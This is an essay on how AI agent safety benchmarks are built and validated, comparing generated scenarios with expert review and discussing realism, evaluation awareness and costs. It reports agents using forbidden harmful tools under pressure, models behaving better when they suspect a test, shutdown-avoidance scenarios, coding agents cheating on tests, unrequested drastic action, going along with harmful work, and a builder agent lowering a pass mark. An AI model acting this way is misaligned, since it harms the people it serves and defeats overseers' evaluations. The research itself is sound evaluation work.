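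Before the generator started, people defined the dangerous capabilities, matched them to workplaces and job roles, and wrote out the levels of pressure. Afterwards, 54 reviewers with degrees in subjects such as chemistry, biology and computer science answered ten questions about the scenarios' realism and coherence, and the team removed any that reviewers called incoherent. Pairing each of the remaining 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure gave 5,874 tasks.

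The argument is reasonable, because an expert can read a scenario much faster than write one. But the method still needs experts. Without 54 suitable reviewers, the team would have had thousands of laboratory scenarios and no way to know whether they matched how laboratories work.

In each scenario, the agent has a job to finish and a forbidden tool that would finish it. The instructions name the tool and describe the harm it would do. A safe tool is also available, but it returns an error every time, and the agent learns that the error isn't its fault. Up to 12 messages from increasingly senior senders then raise the pressure with deadlines, losses or talk of replacing the agent. At the refund desk, the refund tool would keep failing, and the only working tool would take Dana's $36 from another customer's account.

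The score is the share of tasks in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point. The last column shows the results when the tool had a harmless-sounding name.

| Model | No pressure messages | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
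| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe without pressure, but under full pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash uses the forbidden tool about six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4. A team that wrote only scenarios without pressure would have missed this difference.

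But the 77.8% is not an estimate of how Gemini 2.0 Flash behaves at work. Few jobs combine a safe tool that never works, a forbidden one that always does, and a dozen increasingly desperate messages. Sehwag and colleagues say that both tools can complete the task, so the agent's choice reflects only its tendency. In the runs, however, the safe tool never works, so the agent is choosing between failing at its job and breaking a rule. That choice is worth testing, but it differs from the one the paper describes.

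The effect of renaming the tool looks more reliable, because the scenario and the warning stay the same. o4-mini's rate nearly quadrupled when a name like `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` became `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that models react to alarming words more than to consequences. The experiment can't distinguish this from another explanation, that such a blatant name makes the agent suspect a test and therefore behave well.

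When asked directly, the models said more than 99% of the time that they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tool. Knowing a rule isn't the same as promising to keep it, but their answers were clearly a poor guide to their behaviour, which bears on questionnaires like those of Perez and colleagues.

### Two students and 160 scenarios

Full human review is unusual, and for *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) had people check only a sample. They describe their system as fully automated, although experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each of its 16 kinds of risk. GPT-5.4 used these to write 100 candidates per risk, and automatic scoring and selection reduced them to 60. The benchmark therefore has 960 generated scenarios and 112 hand-written ones. GPT-5.4 also builds the tools, plays a pushy user and acts as the main judge. The judges rated 47.1% of runs unsafe, averaged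 over all the judges and the 12 agents tested.

Two students with a background in AI each reviewed 160 of the 960 generated scenarios. They rated each scenario's risk label, realism and tool design from 1 to 5, and a scenario passed if all three ratings were at least 3. Of the 320 judgments, 307 passed (95.9%). The reviewers tagged faults in 13 scenarios, most often an unclear role or task or a risk label that didn't fit. A few had tools that didn't suit the task, or implausible pressure or consequences.

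The pass rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Each student had two hours, or 45 seconds per scenario. The team also took the first ten scenarios for each risk from the filter's output, so if that output was ordered by score, the students saw the highest-scoring ones.

The agreement figures are a bigger problem. The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 147 scenarios and disagreed on 13. There were only 13 failing judgments in total, so they never failed the same scenario. Their agreement rate of 91.9% is about what would be expected by chance, since two people who each passed 96% of scenarios at random would agree about 92% of the time. The review therefore shows that nearly all the scenarios look acceptable at a glance, but not which ones are faulty.

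The reviewers also had to judge the realism of work they may never have done. In one scenario, an assistant in a building-permit office reads a summary that lists all of a site's inspections as passed, but the records show that a fire-safety check is still open. A rushed user wants the permit closed. Someone from a permit office would know whether the software allows a permit to be closed while a check is open, but an outsider would find the scenario plausible.

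In a separate check of the verdicts on agents' behaviour, four annotators worked in pairs on 160 complete runs. In 80% of cases, both members of a pair agreed on whether the agent had acted safely. The judge model, GPT-5.4, agreed with individual annotators almost as often, in 78.1% of cases.

In one published example, an agent has to recommend cheap office headsets. The user then says that reliability and appearance matter, and asks the agent to make a stronger brand the main recommendation and keep the cheaper one as a fallback. When the agent does so, the judge marks the run unsafe because the agent changed its goal without confirming, though many people would say it had followed the user's new instructions.

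### How researchers measure realism

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of behavioural tests. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that models pick up on clues such as testing jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal conversations. Models and people also largely agreed on which scenarios seemed authentic. A person writing a scenario by hand can easily leave in all of these clues.

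The simplest way to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested is to search its reasoning and replies for remarks that say so. This misses models that suspect a test but don't mention it. Researchers can also show a model the finished conversation and ask how realistic it was. But *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests.

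They prefer a comparison. A judge model sees two conversations, one from a test and one from real use, and has to pick the test. The result is

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge takes the test for the real conversation ÷ all pairs

If the judge compares one refund test with 25 real refund chats and gets eight of the pairs wrong, the test's win rate is 32%. A rate of 50% would mean the judge can't tell the test from the real chats.

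In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use how often models voice suspicion as a lower bound on how often they recognise tests. They consider how often a judge picks out the test from a pair to be probably close to an upper bound, because the judge knows that one of the pair is a test and an agent at work has no such knowledge. The bounds are far apart in the earlier work they cite. Some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of tests, while in other work models picked out the test in 95% of pairs.

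Suppose an agent lies to 10% of real customers but never lies when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspects 20% of the test scenarios, the measured rate is 8%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it suspects 95% of them, the measured rate is 0.5%, and the owner will think the agent is honest.

### Generated tests next to real use

Both teams used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model, the auditor, gets a short instruction and improvises a scenario around the tested model. Kissane and colleagues used it to test whether a coding agent cheats when it can't pass a test honestly. The generated scenarios fooled the judge in only 4.6% of pairs. With grounded generation, in which the auditor could copy from a library of real instructions, tool definitions and code, that rate rose to 32.8%.

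In a scenario where the agent learns that it will be shut down and could prevent this, the win rate stayed near zero even with the library. Rewriting the auditor's instruction in more realistic detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it to 19.3%. An agent that reads about its own shutdown has good reason to suspect a test, no matter how authentic the files are.

When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with one another, it also tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as tests. Gemini 3 Pro did this less. A low win rate may therefore partly reflect a scenario's subject, and comparing a test about fraud with ordinary coding sessions puts the test at an unfair disadvantage.

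*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that more lifelike user messages didn't make whole conversations harder to distinguish from real ones. The audit conversations were still recognizable by their harmful subjects and unnatural course.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried using more computing time. The auditor drafts four versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft twice, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. For coding tasks, the team also ran the tested model inside real software, such as Claude Code. The table shows the realism win rates.

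| Tested model | All topics, plain Petri | All topics, with revision | Coding, plain Petri | Coding, in real software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Some of the gain from revision may be an artefact, because a copy of the tested model picked the drafts and another copy judged the result. The revised tests may fit what that model rates as realistic without being more realistic. But other judges found that the models also voiced suspicion less often.

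Even after revision, the four models picked out the generated test in 74% to 94% of pairs, so generated safety scenarios are still fairly easy to tell from real use. Neither team ran the same comparison on hand-written scenarios, so it is unknown whether those are harder to tell from real use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) say in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that both hand-written and synthetic prompts can be recognisable as tests.

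The shop could run the missing experiment itself. A clerk would write ten conversations in which a manager pressures the agent to refuse refunds, and a generator would write ten from the same outline. A judge would compare both sets with real chats that involve some kind of pressure.

### Does a more realistic test give a different answer?

Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the coding tests became more realistic. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often, but with wide error bars. They note that models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain they are being tested, and at a win rate of 32.8% a model could still recognise many of the tests.

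Ahlqvist and colleagues found that their score for worrying behaviour rose for the two Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5.

In the plain tests, GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour was mostly drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. An artificial scenario produced this behaviour by combining documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to. The more realistic tests never produced that combination, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead.

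Artificial scenarios had hidden Sonnet 4.6's tendency to go along with harmful tasks. The model refused in the artificial tests, where the harm was obvious. In the realistic tests, the harm was part of routine work for a plausible boss or built up gradually, and the model often went along after noting the problem in its reasoning. For example, an agent handling refunds might refuse an order to cheat a customer but use a new "standard reply" that leaves out the customer's right to a refund.

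Revision also pulled the tests away from their original purpose, especially for GPT-5.5. This drift could have explained the score changes, but GPT-5.5's score still fell in the tests that stayed on topic.

Realism isn't always the best use of the money. For about the same cost as revision, Ahlqvist and colleagues could let the auditor continue for 235 turns, try many branches and keep the worst one. The resulting conversations were less realistic but showed more worrying behaviour. This method suits a team looking for the worst a model might do, but a shop that wants to know how often its agent misleads customers needs the realistic version.

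### Starting from real conversations

Some researchers avoid inventing situations. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI replays past conversations to it and studies its replies. OpenAI says that traditional tests start from a particular misbehaviour and choose situations to match, so they may poorly reflect how often it occurs across all uses. In OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, replaying conversations predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. A baseline of deliberately challenging prompts was right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. These figures are OpenAI's own and don't separate prompts written by people from those written by models.

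*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) combines the two approaches by having a generated test take over partway through a real session. The evaluators check whether the continuation looks less real than the session it started from. A third of the real sessions they compare it with contain misbehaviour, so misbehaviour alone doesn't reveal which session is the test. This removes much of the unfairness of comparing tests about harm with harmless conversations.

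Replaying old conversations can't cover everything, and *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* still calls traditional tests crucial for rare dangers. A shop could replay a year of refund chats and learn a lot about how a new agent treats ordinary customers. But if no manager has yet asked an agent to cheat anyone, the chats can't show how the new agent would respond, so someone has to write that scenario.

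## Ways of dividing the work between experts and generators

An expert can write one scenario and leave the variations to a generator. For example, a clerk could write a case in which a manager presses the agent to refuse refunds, and the generator could vary the customer, the product and the manager's excuse. People who build tests this way hold a third view of the dispute, that the two methods complement each other. Generators are fast and can check that a task fits its rules, while experts know which cases matter and can decide the right answer.

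The expert's time is the main expense, so a team has to decide how to use it. In the refund desk example, the expert is the clerk, who could choose documents or write examples before the generator starts. The clerk could also settle the policy and let software check each task against it, or read the finished tasks, whether all or a random sample.

### What a usable task costs

Suppose a draft task costs g dollars to generate, and a reviewer who earns w dollars an hour spends r hours on it. If the reviewer accepts a share p of the drafts, each usable task costs

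(g + r × w) / p

because the team also pays for the drafts it rejects. An expert who needs a hours to write a task by hand costs a × w.

If an expert earns $100 an hour and takes two hours to write a task, the time *ClawEnvKit* assumes, the task costs $200. Generating a draft costs $0.08 in Auto-ClawEval. If 73% of drafts are usable, about the share that Gill and colleagues found valid in the remade CondaQA, and an expert spends half an hour reviewing each draft, a usable task costs ($0.08 + $50)/0.73, or about $69. The table shows the cost for other values.

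| Review time per draft | 40% accepted | 73% accepted | 95% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $63 | $34 | $26 |
| 30 minutes | $125 | $69 | $53 |
| 1 hour | $250 | $137 | $105 |
| 1.5 hours | $375 | $206 | $158 |

Model fees barely matter here. Raising g from 8 cents to $5 only raises the cost per accepted item from $69 to $75. If g is negligible, generation is cheaper as long as r/a is smaller than p. If 73% of items are accepted and writing one by hand takes two hours, generation stops saving money when reviewing each item takes about an hour and a half. Checking Dana's $36 against five rules takes a few minutes, so review for a refund desk is well below that limit. Checking a research-level mathematics problem can mean solving it again, so generation may save little there.

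A replacement costs $69, so by the same calculation a reviewer should repair a bad draft if the repair takes less than about 41 minutes.

The comparison is a little unfair to generation because it assumes that every hand-written task is sound. If a second expert spends half an hour reviewing each hand-written task and accepts 90% of them, each accepted task costs 2.5 × $100 / 0.9, or about $278.

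### Choosing the sources and writing the seeds

An expert who works before the generator starts does the same amount of work whether the generator writes a hundred tasks or ten thousand. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* uses 112 expert-written scenarios to produce 960 more, and τ²-bench produces 2,285 combinations from 15 groups of faults.

People can also choose existing material and have an agent turn it into tests. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) did this with published creativity tests. Models and graduate students screened 3,101 papers, which yielded 497 benchmarks. Of these, 327 could run through an ordinary connection to a model. An agent then converted them into a common format. It read each paper, loaded the data, copied the prompts and any judge-model settings, wrote the code, compared the scoring with the paper's description and ran a few items. This produced 159 scenarios,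 of which 78 are in the first release.

The agent didn't have to invent any tasks, and it had a paper to consult for every decision. It still made mistakes. Beaty and colleagues reviewed 155 completed attempts and found these faults:

- The agent made up a scoring rule where the paper hadn't defined one precisely. This was the most common fault.
- It left out the settings for the judge model.
- It paraphrased the prompts instead of copying them.
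- Less often, it mixed up the names of measures, drifted away from the paper's task, dropped the images from a test that needed them, or reversed the direction of a task.

Most of these faults wouldn't make the code crash. If an agent reversed the direction of the refund tasks while converting them, the test would still run, but it would reward agents for refusing valid returns.

The team added an automatic check for each kind of fault. One check requires the agent to cite a file or a section of the paper for every scoring rule, much as Bercovich wants human authors to cite a source for anything they call standard in the field. If the agent can't find a passage to cite, a person knows there is a gap to fill. Four team members also reviewed between 60 and 71 benchmarks each, comparing each benchmark's prompts, data and scoring with the original.

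An audit of the scoring code found another fault, one that a programmer would spot but an expert on creativity probably wouldn't. Of 35 graders that used a judge model, 23 took the first whole number in the judge's reply as the score, or recorded a zero if there was none. If a judge had replied, "On a scale of 1 to 5, the story deserves a 4," the score would have been 1. Beaty and colleagues report that this spoiled only 0.32% of the ratings, probably because the judges mostly replied with just a number.

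### Fixing the rules and leaving the tasks to a solver

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, have people supply the rules and the tools, and let software do nearly everything else. The starting point is a manual like the shop's refund policy, though it can run to more than 16,000 words. The system then works in five steps:

1. A model splits the manual into sections and links those that refer to one another. The system picks a few related sections, favouring ones that earlier tasks have covered least, and the model writes four scenarios about them.
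2. For each scenario, the model writes checks on the agent's tool calls. A check can require a call, forbid it, or demand that it come before or after another.
3. Separately, the model turns the same sections into formal rules, which give the conditions for using each tool and what changes afterwards.
4. A solver, which is a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of logical conditions, compares the checks with the rules. It looks for a sequence of up to 16 calls that passes every check but breaks a rule, which suggests that the checks are too weak. It also looks for a sequence that obeys the rules but fails a single check, which suggests that this check is too strict.
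5. A model repairs whichever side seems wrong, and the solver tries again, for up to five rounds.

In one example, an employee wants a monitor that is in stock. The manual requires the agent to check the inventory before it sends someone to fetch the item. The checks required both calls but not in that order, and the solver found a sequence that sent someone to fetch the monitor before looking at the inventory. The model then added the ordering requirement to the checks.

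Checks like these catch errors that a comparison of databases misses, such as an agent refunding Dana before looking up her order. They still can't catch an agent that refunds her without waiting for her confirmation, because the confirmation is a message, not a tool call. One of the retail tasks avoids the problem by having the customer include the confirmation in the request.

Anand and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to generate 703 scenarios in six domains, the three from τ²-bench plus airline cabin safety, office purchasing and travel, and a video-game hospital. With repairs, the solver validated 297 of them. The team read all 297, corrected some and removed 12, leaving 285. The solver thus raised the share that reviewers accepted to 96%. By the cost formula, at half an hour per task, review would cost about $52 for each task kept, plus the fees for all 703 drafts.

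They found several faults that the solver could not detect. In some airline tasks, the checks expected city names, but the booking tool takes airport codes, so an agent that used the tool properly would fail. Another check accepted a delivery address only in one exact spelling. Some tasks were trivial because the model had written them from the manual's introduction. In the video-game hospital, a diabetic patient needed high-glucose food, and the check accepted only cookies. The manual also lists cake, yogurt and soda, but in a section the system hadn't picked for the task.

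Comparing checks with rules can miss a gap they share, as the cookie example shows. Anand and colleagues say they never found the same hallucination in the checks and the rules, but both came from the same excerpt, so both lacked the list of other foods. τ²-bench had a similar weakness, since a model wrote its unit tests and its code from one document.

The inspection seems to have missed some faults too. In one published task, the agent has to say which payment methods an airline customer has saved, and in another it has to give a customer's reservation numbers. The only check in each is that the agent looks up the customer's profile, so an agent that then read out the wrong card would still pass. In a task that the paper presents as especially interesting, the user tells the agent to give a patient eye drops for an irritation, but inspecting her reveals a faint glow, a sign of radiation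 poisoning. The manual prescribes anti-radiation medication, but the printed checks require bed rest. Unless that is a misprint, neither the solver nor the people caught the error.

None of these inspectors needed to know a trade, because the manual was supposed to contain the answers. Trade knowledge matters more for the 406 scenarios that the solver didn't validate. The system can pass such cases to a person, along with the conflict and suggested repairs, but the team discarded them for this benchmark. According to Anand and colleagues, conflicts that survive the repairs mainly arise where the manual is ambiguous. The cracked kettle would be such a case at the refund desk. Discarding every unresolved case leaves a test of the clear rules, but agents most need testing on the unclear ones, where the clerk's judgment is also most valuable. The agent in AGC-Bench also went wrong most often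 where its source was imprecise. A team with only a few hours of expert time could reasonably spend them on the cases its software couldn't settle.

### Reviewing everything

Psychologists reviewed all of *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) after it was generated. The benchmark tests which value an agent acts on when two values conflict. For example, a customer might ask for a refund one day after the deadline, and the agent would have to choose between being kind and following the rules.

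Models take ideas from six existing benchmarks, merge similar ones and write a program for each, with its own data and tools. A test agent tries permitted and forbidden requests on the program, and a repair agent fixes what goes wrong. For each task, the generator gets two values from a psychological inventory. It writes a situation in which they conflict, then a sample solution for each value, with the steps that distinguish the two. A model also drafts the scoring rubric.

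Software had tested the environments before the psychologists saw them, so the psychologists mostly considered questions that running code can't answer. They asked whether an agent might plausibly meet the situation at work, and whether the tools, data and rules made sense together. For the tasks, they also asked whether each listed step expressed its intended value, and whether the conflict stayed hidden until the agent acted. The generator already had instructions not to name either value, use a synonym or write phrases like "choose between". The psychologists repaired tasks that fell short and rewrote some from scratch.

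Experts also proofread the rubrics. A model can list sensible items but misjudge how much each mistake matters. For *ScienceAgentBench* (2024), an expert lowered the points for several items in a rubric that GPT-4o had drafted for a geography task.

Dong and colleagues kept 394 of 450 candidate environments. The 12% they removed included duplicates, and they repaired some environments instead of dropping them, so 12% isn't an error rate.

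At half an hour per task and $100 an hour, reviewing all 4,335 tasks would cost about $217,000 before any repairs, compared with $867,000 to write them by hand at two hours each.

The choice of expert reviewers also matters. A psychologist can judge whether a step expresses loyalty, but these tasks come from 16 domains, and someone who has never worked at a refund desk can only guess whether a refund case is realistic. *PropensityBench* had reviewers with degrees in the subjects of its scenarios, who are better suited to judging realism. A benchmark about the values of refund agents would need both a psychologist and a refund clerk as reviewers.

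### Reviewing a sample

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that relies on automatic checks and a small audit. The tasks are changes that Meta's engineers have already made to the company's code. The tested agent gets the title and summary of a change, along with the code as it was before, and writes its own version. GPT-5.5 compares this version with the engineers' and scores it from 0 to 100. Because the engineers have already supplied the problem and a solution, the agent that builds the tasks only has to pick suitable changes and present them.

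That agent works in a loop. It writes a database query to select changes, then runs models of known relative strength on them. It accepts the benchmark if each model beats those in weaker groups by at least five points and all pass rates lie between 10% and 85%. Otherwise it looks for the reason and changes the query, the prompt or, as a last resort, the pass mark. A person reviews every acceptance. Early on, one model scored 0% because its name had been entered incorrectly. The agent treated the score as a sign of weakness, lowered the pass mark and accepted the benchmark, which the team had to retract.

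The team built benchmarks for five groups of developers, drawing on about 600 tasks. Three engineers then split a random sample of 30 tasks between them and rated 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. They also reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed an agent for missing a detail, such as the priority of an item, that the task description left out. The `get_annotation` task in SWE-bench Verified had the same fault.

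The loop's conditions can't reveal such a fault if it lowers every model's score about equally, because the models stay in the same order. Shahidi and colleagues also tried graders they knew to be broken. One read only the agent's own account of its work, not the code, and still put all five pairs of models in the right order. The conditions rejected it only because its pass rates, 90% to 96%, were too high.

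Accepting a benchmark because it ranks models as expected could also be circular, so the team tested the finished benchmarks on comparisons not used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of tasks and GPT-5.4 60.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low. Both differences are in the expected direction, which is decent evidence that the benchmarks measure more than the quirks of the models used in building them.

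A sample of 30 tasks gives only a rough estimate of how many in a set of 600 are poor. Six poor tasks out of 30 is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%, so the full set could contain roughly 50 to 230 poor tasks.

A sample without any faults also leaves a lot of room. If a share q of all tasks is faulty, the chance of drawing n sound tasks in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest fault rate that is still compatible with such a sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

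(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Thirty clean tasks rule out only fault rates above about 10%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 300. The size of the full set hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. At half an hour per task and $100 an hour, an audit of 300 tasks costs $15,000 whether the generator wrote 3,000 tasks or 300,000.

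This only works for a random sample, and the one that the students reviewed for *ForesightSafety-SAGE* wasn't random.

The bound also covers only faults that the reviewer can see. A programmer who finds nothing wrong in 300 refund tasks has shown that the amounts follow the policy, but not that the shop would want to refund them. If a reviewer notices a share s of the faults, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). With 300 clean tasks, a reviewer who notices half of all faults can rule out rates above 2%, while one who notices a twentieth can rule out only rates above 20%.

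Auditing a sample does not fix the faulty tasks outside it, so an audit is most useful for finding faults with a common cause, which the team can then correct everywhere. A sample of 30 tasks has a 79% chance of including a fault that affects 5% of tasks, but only a 26% chance of including one that affects 1%. Shahidi and colleagues found from their sample of 30 that task descriptions tend to leave out details, and they propose a filter that would remove or rewrite such tasks across the whole set.

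### Cases that nobody wrote

The third view's weakness is that reviewers correct what they see and may not notice what is missing. If a task leaves out the open dispute, Dana's $36 looks right to the clerk who reads it, and reviewing every task instead of 30 doesn't reduce this risk. The nine criteria the psychologists applied for *Agent-ValueBench* all concern an environment or task that already exists.

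MANTRA looks for gaps by favouring the sections of the manual that it has used least. But it can't derive a dispute from a manual that never mentions one, and its checks may even penalise the right behaviour. In the three τ²-bench domains, the forbidden call that agents made most often was the transfer to a human colleague, with 224 failures. Anand and colleagues read these as agents giving up on requests they should have handled, which is fair where the policy is complete. A generator given only the shop's five rules could forbid the transfer in Dana's case too, and the check would then fail an agent that rightly handed her dispute to a colleague.

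The loop in Benchmark Factory can create gaps in a benchmark while repairing it. For one group of developers, two models that should have differed scored 70% and 68%. The agent rewrote its query to select larger changes, with three to six files and at least 50 lines, which replaced 81 of the 96 tasks. The models' scores then separated. But an engineer who reads six tasks from that benchmark will find them all reasonable and can't tell from them that small fixes have disappeared. A refund test built in the same way might lose its short requests, including Dana's, which is difficult because of what she doesn't mention.

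The shop could reduce the risk by having the clerk list the kinds of case that matter before seeing any generated task. With two clerks, it could also estimate how many kinds are still missing. Suppose one clerk lists 12 kinds and the other lists 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second clerk has listed two thirds of the first clerk's kinds. If the second clerk's 10 are also two thirds of all the kinds, the total is 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is missing. The estimate assumes that the clerks forget different things, though, and two people who have worked at the same desk will tend to forget the same ones. If neither has ever handled a dispute, disputes won't be on either list, and the estimate will be too low.
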